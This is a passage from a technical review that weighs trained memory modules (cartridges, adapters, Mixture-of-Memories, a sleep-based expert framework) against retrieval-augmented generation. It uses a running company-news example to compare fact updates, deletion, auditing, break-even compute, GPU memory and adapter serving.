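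A gain of less than two points is small for a network trained on all of English Wikipedia. Text retrieval did worse in the same experiment, where BM25 passages lowered the mean to 29.5, but this was a weak form of RAG. In the xRAG experiments, passages raised a Mistral model's average score by seven points. When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of memory with the same teacher, on much less data, the difference in F1 was too small to rule out chance. ResMem's better teacher therefore probably explains much of its lead.

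Like MLP Memory, ResMem can't take in a single new fact without more training.

### Making single facts writable again

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, keep the trained memories unchanged and put new facts in a separate store. The system has three fixed parts: the language model, a memory like MLP Memory that takes the model's internal vectors as input, and a second memory that takes the text itself. For each token, a small router weights the parts based on how uncertain the model is and how much the parts disagree.

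The store holds questions with their answers. A new fact goes through these steps:

1. The analysts add the question "Who is Tarnholm's chief executive?" and the answer "Ines Falk". No training takes place.
2. When a user asks something, a search compares the question with every stored one, by embedding and by shared words, and returns the best match.
3. A small classifier, the gate, estimates whether the stored answer is right for this question.
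4. If the estimate is high enough, the stored answer gets 80% of the probability at each step, so the model copies it exactly. Otherwise, the three fixed parts answer without the store.

Lu and colleagues keep the store outside the router because the store is empty or nearly empty while the router trains. The router therefore learns to give it little weight, and continues to do so after the store is filled. With identical contents, the store raised scores by about 8 to 9 points when it had its own gate, but by only about 1 point when the router controlled it. The same would happen to any module the analysts filled after training the router.

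Lu and colleagues tested updates by adding 200 facts that the model had got wrong. The share of questions about these facts that the model answered exactly rose from 0.5% to 100% on Llama 3.1 8B and to 99.5% on Mistral 7B. Of 400 other answers that had been right, one changed. The system gave the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* as "May 11, 2018" instead of 2017.

The test questions and the stored ones had identical wording, so the near-perfect scores show only that the system can find and copy an entry. The test did not include paraphrases, which GRACE handled poorly. Lu and colleagues also warn that wrong matches will become more likely as the store grows.

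On five sets of questions, the full system raised Mistral's average from 32.1 to 37.1, compared with 36.1 for MLP Memory and 33.4 for text RAG. It beat MLP Memory by only one point, even though its store in these tests held questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which the other two methods didn't have. MLP Memory gained almost four points here, while Han and colleagues measured a gain of about one point with the same base model, so these averages depend heavily on the details of the test.

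Mixture-of-Memories took 45 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 135 for RAG and 32 for the model alone. It generated 35 tokens per second, while kNN-LM, which searches at every token, generated only 9.

The analysts could handle Tuesday's change by replacing one entry and Friday's withdrawal by deleting one. But an ordinary search over short texts makes this possible. The search returns only one entry per question, so the system cannot combine stored facts. The gate might also reject a correct update, because one of its inputs is the probability that the fixed parts give to the stored answer. That probability will be low if they give "Aalders" a high one.

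### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's blog post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presents a method that adds experts while a model is in use, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might change its weights every 1,000 steps and a slower one every 10,000. New information reaches the fast block first, and the block's next update could erase what it learned before.

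The model therefore pauses before each update of a fast block:

1. It computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block.
3. The teacher is the model as it was before the pause. The student has the new weights in the fast block and the new expert in the slower one. Training changes only the new expert, so that the student's predictions match the teacher's.
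4. The model applies the new weights and clears any experts that earlier pauses had added to the fast block.

At these rates, the slower block gains ten experts before its own update. The same procedure then moves their contents to the next block. Information that was once only in the prompt can thus end up in lasting weights. The number of experts keeps growing only in the slowest block.

During the pause the model receives no outside text, so it trains on text it generates itself. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher does. In a second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model generates more practice material and keeps what seems most likely to improve its performance. It also switches on some experts at random to combine knowledge from unrelated subjects.

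Without the dreaming phase, Llama-based models with 3 and 8 billion weights did better than earlier methods at learning new categories of text one after another. They also did better than cartridges on questions about long documents, including LongHealth's patient records, and more rounds of transfer improved the results.

Training on self-generated text is a risk for the Tarnholm feed. If the model never writes the first-quarter revenue during the pause, nothing trains the new expert to preserve it. Friday's withdrawal would be even harder to handle, because Behrouz and colleagues assign experts to periods of use rather than to documents, and by the end of the week the figure from Monday's report may have moved through several experts.

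## Whether modules can replace retrieval

The argument that modules could replace retrieval has five premises:

1. A module keeps the facts that questions will need.
2. The system can find the right module for each question.
3. Several modules can work together.
4. The analysts can write, replace and remove facts fast enough.
5. Using a module saves enough to repay the cost of making it.

Well-trained cartridges and large adapters keep much of a prose document's content, but they tend to lose figures from tables, which the analysts need most. The most dependable way to find a module is to search the text it came from, so the system still needs search. Separately trained modules also interfere with one another, and joint training has come close to solving this only for a small, fixed collection.

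Modules might therefore replace the passages in the prompt, but not yet the search that finds them. Whether replacing the passages is worthwhile depends on how easily the analysts can change the store and how much it costs to run.

### Writing and replacing facts

Most modules can be made quickly enough for a daily feed. On the long documents of 2WikiMultihopQA, Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork generated an adapter in 0.2 seconds, while training one on 25 generated questions took 465 seconds. Indexing text needs no training, but few of the analysts' users would notice a delay of several minutes.

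Replacing part of a document is harder. Suppose Tarnholm's annual report is still correct except for one page that names Aalders. With text, the analysts can edit one sentence and re-index the passage, but with a module they have to edit the source and rebuild the whole module, because nobody can identify which of its numbers store Aalders's name. Putting a correction beside the old version is unreliable with either method. In Shepard's tests with text and saved caches, the model followed a plainly worded correction only about a third of the time.

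### Removing facts and checking what remains

If every report has its own module, the analysts can withdraw a report by deleting one file and its index entry. But Hardalov and colleagues train their cartridges together, so conversations about one document also adjust the cartridges that serve as distractors. Some information from Tarnholm's report could therefore remain in another company's cartridge. The amount is probably small, because their model did worse with only the wrong patients' cartridges than with no records at all.

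They also suggest putting related documents, such as a company's quarterly reports, into one cartridge. That would make the right cartridge easier to find, but withdrawing one report would mean retraining the whole cartridge. Storing the reports as text creates a similar but smaller problem, since the analysts must also delete any saved KV caches and notes that repeat the withdrawn figure.

RAG can show the user the passage it retrieved, and the user can check whether the passage supports the answer. A system with one module per document can name the document but can quote it only from a saved copy. Even then, the user cannot tell from the quotation whether the module held the same information.

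The training material can add errors. Hardalov and colleagues examined the conversations that the original self-study method produced for nine earnings reports. Of the 688 different numbers in them, 41% appeared in the reports, 50% were calculations or rounded figures, and 9% were invented. An auditor could find an invented number in the conversations, if the developer kept them, but could not read it in the finished cartridge. Hardalov and colleagues also warn that sensitive information in cartridges may be hard to audit or redact, and that it is unclear how much of it someone could extract.

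| Task | Text passages | One module per document | One module for many documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one figure | Edit the passage and index it again | Edit the source and make a new module | Retrain on everything except that figure |
| Cite a source | Quote the passage | Name the document | Usually impossible |
| Audit the contents | Read or search them | Ask test questions and inspect the training material | The same, with more to check |
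| Restrict access | Filter passages by user | Filter modules by user | Train a separate module for each group of users |

Separate modules are therefore almost as good as retrieved text for deleting information and controlling access, but not for citing sources or auditing. The modules that save the most space, by sharing weights among documents, are also the hardest to control.

### The break-even number of questions

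Let W be the computation needed to make one module and s the computation that using modules saves on each question. With D documents and Q questions, the modules repay their cost when Qs is greater than DW. The break-even number of questions per document is therefore

N = W/s.

The analysts must receive that many questions before the document goes out of date or they switch language models, because they would have to remake the module in either case.

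For cartridges, Hardalov and colleagues put the main cost at 100 to 200 training questions per document. They find that 10 to 20 passes over this material are often enough for 95% of the best performance. On LongHealth's patient records, cartridges with 2,673 entries in total matched the best text RAG result, which used 9,860 tokens. Turning these figures into a break-even number requires some assumptions:

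- Training on a token costs three times as much as reading it, as in Su and colleagues' estimate for adapters.
- Each training question and its answer have 500 tokens together.
- The model reads the 11,700-token record once, saves the cache, and writes all the answers from it. Writing a token costs as much as reading one.
- The larger model that writes the questions costs nothing.
- A cartridge entry costs as much as a token of text in the prompt.

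With 100 questions and 10 passes, the cost is

W = 11,700 + 100 × 500 + 3 × 10 × 100 × 500 ≈ 1.56 million tokens.

With 200 questions and 20 passes, it is about 6.11 million. The saving is 9,860 − 2,673 = 7,187 tokens per question, so N is between about 220 and 850.

The last assumption understates the saving from cartridges, because the system loads their entries without computing them. If the work of loading is negligible, the saving is the full 9,860 tokens and N falls to between about 160 and 620. Hardalov and colleagues suggest a much larger advantage, since the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. But at 12,000 tokens, attention accounts for only about a fifth of the computation in a model of this size, and most of the rest grows in proportion to length.

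The estimate of training tokens is probably too low for these records. Hardalov and colleagues generated 40,000 training examples for each collection, or 2,000 for each of LongHealth's 20 patients, and trained for 80 passes. On the same assumptions, that takes 241 million tokens and raises N to about 33,500. The accuracy and token counts come from this heavier training, so 100 to 200 questions may not be enough to match them. About 100 examples per document is right for their earnings reports, but text did better than cartridges on those.

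Eyuboglu and colleagues' half-hour of training on eight H100 GPUs also takes a lot of computation. If one GPU reads 25,000 tokens a second, a rough figure for a model with 8 billion weights, the eight GPUs could read 360 million tokens in that time. For a 100,000-token text that the model would otherwise read in full for every question, N is about 3,600. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that training can run at night on idle machines, which lowers the price of W, and that their program was not optimized.

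If the analysts receive 200 reports and 5,000 questions a week, each report gets an average of 25 questions over its lifetime. That is far too few for cartridges but enough for Parametric RAG's adapters, which break even at about four questions per passage. However, the number of questions varies widely between reports. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that 96.55% of web pages get no visits from Google and another 1.94% get one to ten a month. A firm could make modules for its most popular documents and use text for the others, but it would have to maintain both systems.

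The formula leaves out some of the computation that conversations require. A cartridge has to come before everything else in the context. If a user asks about another company and then about Tarnholm, loading Tarnholm's cartridge at the front invalidates the keys and values of the conversation so far, so the model must recompute them. A text passage avoids this because it can follow the latest message.

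### The same calculation for a generated adapter

A hypernetwork greatly reduces the compute needed to make each module. If generating an adapter for a 3,800-token report takes twice as much compute as reading the report, and the whole report would otherwise be in the prompt for every question, then W is 7,600 tokens, s is 3,800, and N is 2.

This leaves out training the hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps with more than 200,000 tokens of documents in each, or at least 20 billion tokens in total. Even counting only the computation needed to read those documents, it would take 5.3 million questions to save as much as training used, or about 20 years at 5,000 a week. That much training is reasonable only if many firms share the same hypernetwork and language model.

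The calculation also assumes the answers are equally good. If the analysts have to repeat a share f of the questions with the text in the prompt, the saving falls to (1 − f)s. If they repeat half the questions, N doubles. On long research papers, Charakorn and colleagues' adapter reached only about half the score achieved with the text in the prompt, so a high f is realistic.

### Storage and memory

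Hardalov and colleagues report that a cartridge for Qwen3-8B takes about 141 MiB per 1,000 entries, so the 585-entry cartridge for a patient record takes about 82 MiB. At about four characters per token, the record is a 47 kB text file, and its search index takes roughly as much space again. The cartridge is about 1,800 times the size of the text. Even their most compressed cartridges, which average 126 entries, are about 400 times as large as the text.

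A year of the analysts' feed contains 10,400 reports, or about 160 MB of text. Cartridges half as long as the reports, which was the best setting for earnings reports, would take 2.9 TB. Adapters the size of Doc-to-LoRA's would take 50 GB. Both are many times larger than the text, but they fit on ordinary disks, so storage alone is not a strong reason to reject modules.

The result is the opposite for GPU memory, because text expands into a KV cache when the model processes it. For Qwen3-8B, the cache for 9,860 tokens of retrieved text takes up about 1.46 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has about 64 GB left after loading the model, enough to handle 44 questions at once with that much text for each. It could handle about 160 with 2,673 cartridge entries per question, and more than 750 with the 566 entries of the most compressed setting. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the number of tokens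 Llama 8B could produce per second on one GPU fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

For a busy service, this saving in memory is a better argument for cartridges than the saving in reading.

### Saved caches for text passages

The break-even calculation assumes that RAG processes every passage again for every question. A fairer comparison would let RAG reuse earlier computation. *CacheClip* notes that real RAG systems typically process 4,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, and that the same passages often recur. Exact cache reuse rarely helps, however, because the passages can appear in different orders. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) points out that n passages have n! possible orders, or 120 for five passages.

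Joining separately saved passage caches avoids this problem, but *CacheSmith* (2026) notes that it can make the answers worse. *CoinRAG* (2026) gives TurboRAG and Block-attention as examples of this approach.

CacheBlend chooses which tokens to repair by comparing newly computed keys and values in the first layer with the saved ones, according to *SIFT* (2026). In the remaining layers, it recomputes only the 20% of tokens that differ most.

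Making such a cache takes no more computation than reading the passage once. If 20% of the tokens are recomputed, a question with 9,860 tokens of text requires processing only 1,972 of them, so a cartridge can save at most that many per question. Even assuming the light training described earlier and ignoring the computation needed to load the cartridge, the number of questions needed to break even rises from between 160 and 620 to between about 800 and 3,100.

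However, saved caches do not reduce memory use. The full cache for one patient record takes 1.6 GiB, 20 times as much as the cartridge. Moving it is also slow. *MemLLM* (2026), which concerns RAG on a user's own device, describes how the GPU has to load the saved cache twice, once to repair it and again to process the question. Shi and colleagues also found that joined caches lose some accuracy even after repair. Cached text is therefore the better choice when a service has spare memory and few questions per document, while cartridges are better when many users ask about the same long texts at once.

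### Serving many adapters at once

Adapters take less memory, but a GPU works best when it applies the same weights to many requests at once. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that serving systems typically keep thousands of adapters in memory and use special programs to batch requests that need different adapters. Requests for small adapters run more slowly when they share a batch with requests for large ones. This could affect Doc-to-LoRA, whose adapters grow with the document.

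Storing thousands of adapters is routine, but using many at once slows generation. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) processed 256 requests together and varied how many different adapters the requests used. With 8 adapters in use, Mistral 7B took 36 milliseconds to produce the next token for all 256 requests, compared with 80 milliseconds for 128 adapters. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the time rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds.

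Part of the slowdown is avoidable. The standard software reserves enough blocks of GPU work for each adapter to handle the whole batch. An adapter that serves 10 of the 256 requests needs one block of 16 rows but gets 16. In the test with 128 adapters, giving each adapter only as many blocks as the busiest one needs cut the time spent on adapters by 28%.

Li and colleagues save more by switching off each adapter partway through the answer. Together, the two changes increased requests per second by a factor of up to 3 and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. Their adapters were for tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, where the adapter may be needed mainly at the start of the answer. An adapter that holds Falk's name has to stay on until the model has written the name, or the original model may write Aalders instead.

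A feed would also use more adapters than these tests did. Parametric RAG combines three adapters for each question, so 256 users could need 768 different ones at once. Cartridges avoid this difficulty because servers already manage a separate KV cache for each user, as Eyuboglu and colleagues note, and can load a cartridge in the same way.

### A frozen model with search and notes

The opposing position is that modules are unnecessary, because a model with fixed weights can learn from its tasks if it has a long context, good search and written notes. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that are always included in its prompt, and longer documents that it can search later. If one search does not find enough, it can use the results to search again.

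This suits the Tarnholm feed well. On Tuesday, the model changes a line in its notes to "Chief executive: Ines Falk, previously Piet Aalders". On Friday, it writes "First-quarter revenue: withdrawn, no replacement". The notes now show the new chief executive, the old one and the fact that the revenue figure was withdrawn, and anyone can read and correct them. Deleting a module leaves no such record, so the model may guess the missing fact.

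The notes can also stay short, because new facts overwrite old ones. For 200 companies with 20 current facts each, at 20 tokens per fact, the notes come to 80,000 tokens. Their cache would take up 12 GB in Qwen3-8B, but all users could share it, since every prompt starts with the same notes and the cache can be reused exactly. The model would need to reread the notes only after a change. A better model could also use the same notes on the day of its release, while the analysts would have to remake every cartridge and adapter for it.

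Good note-taking is a general skill, so a developer could train a model to do it once for all users, for example by rewarding notes that help a fresh copy of the model with later tasks. Writing notes costs money, but the cost per question falls quickly as the user asks more questions. *MemoryCPT* (2026), which builds a searchable memory from long conversations, reports a total cost of 2.6 cents per question if the user asks only one, falling to about 0.06 cents per question after 50 to 100 questions.

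Longer contexts would make the approach stronger. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. It estimates that a person reads and thinks through about 100,000 tokens of text a day at work, or 35 million a year. Screenshots use far more tokens. At two a second, they fill a million tokens in half an hour of computer use.

Memory is also a serious limit. Qwen3-8B would need a 5 TB KV cache to hold 35 million tokens, so a model like it could not keep a year of work in its context without heavy compression. Epoch AI also reports that Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token context because of its cost. In one simulated business, models sometimes lost track of what they were doing well before their context was full.

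The tests described earlier give this position only moderate support. The best model was right 66% of the time on Kim and colleagues' artificial stories, and the best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. Both results leave room for improvement, but neither study tested modules under the same conditions.

### The case for memory in the weights

The most direct reply comes from Engram, a company that is building the alternative. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe their work there in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. (Lin also led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning.) They say that Engram trains a separate model for each team within a workspace, using LoRA adapters, prefixes and sparse designs, and that its partners include Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Engram needs access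 to a model's weights, so open models are the easiest for it to use.

Their main objection to search is that the model has to know what to look for. A longtime employee might notice, without being asked, that a new project resembles an old one, and they argue that such connections can form only in the weights. They also object to the cost of having a model read the same files repeatedly.

The objection about search has some support. On WikiBigEdit, a single search found both facts for only 10% of the questions that needed two. But modules have not been shown to do better. When SHINE's adapter held the first of two linked facts and the model's own weights held the second, the model almost never got the final answer right. A model that searches in several steps could use the first fact to look for the second, as long as the question contains enough information to find the first.

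The argument about connections is more plausible for knowledge that isn't written in any document, such as how the analysts usually treat a restated profit. A module trained on years of their work might learn the pattern, while a search would have no single passage to retrieve. These habits also change slowly, so Tuesday's and Friday's problems would arise less often.

Biderman and Lin do not propose to give up retrieval. They say that their models always work with some knowledge and tools outside the weights. Biderman calls the question of what to keep in the weights and what to keep outside them "an unsolved problem" and says that constantly changing facts are hard to put into weights. Most of the Tarnholm feed consists of such facts.

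For the analysts, a single adapter for the firm's own habits would be easier to justify than thousands of adapters for reports. It would need no router and would serve all 5,000 questions a week, so its training cost per question would be small. It would save little computation, though, because written instructions at the start of every prompt can already be cached with little computation. Its value would depend on whether it gave better answers than those instructions.
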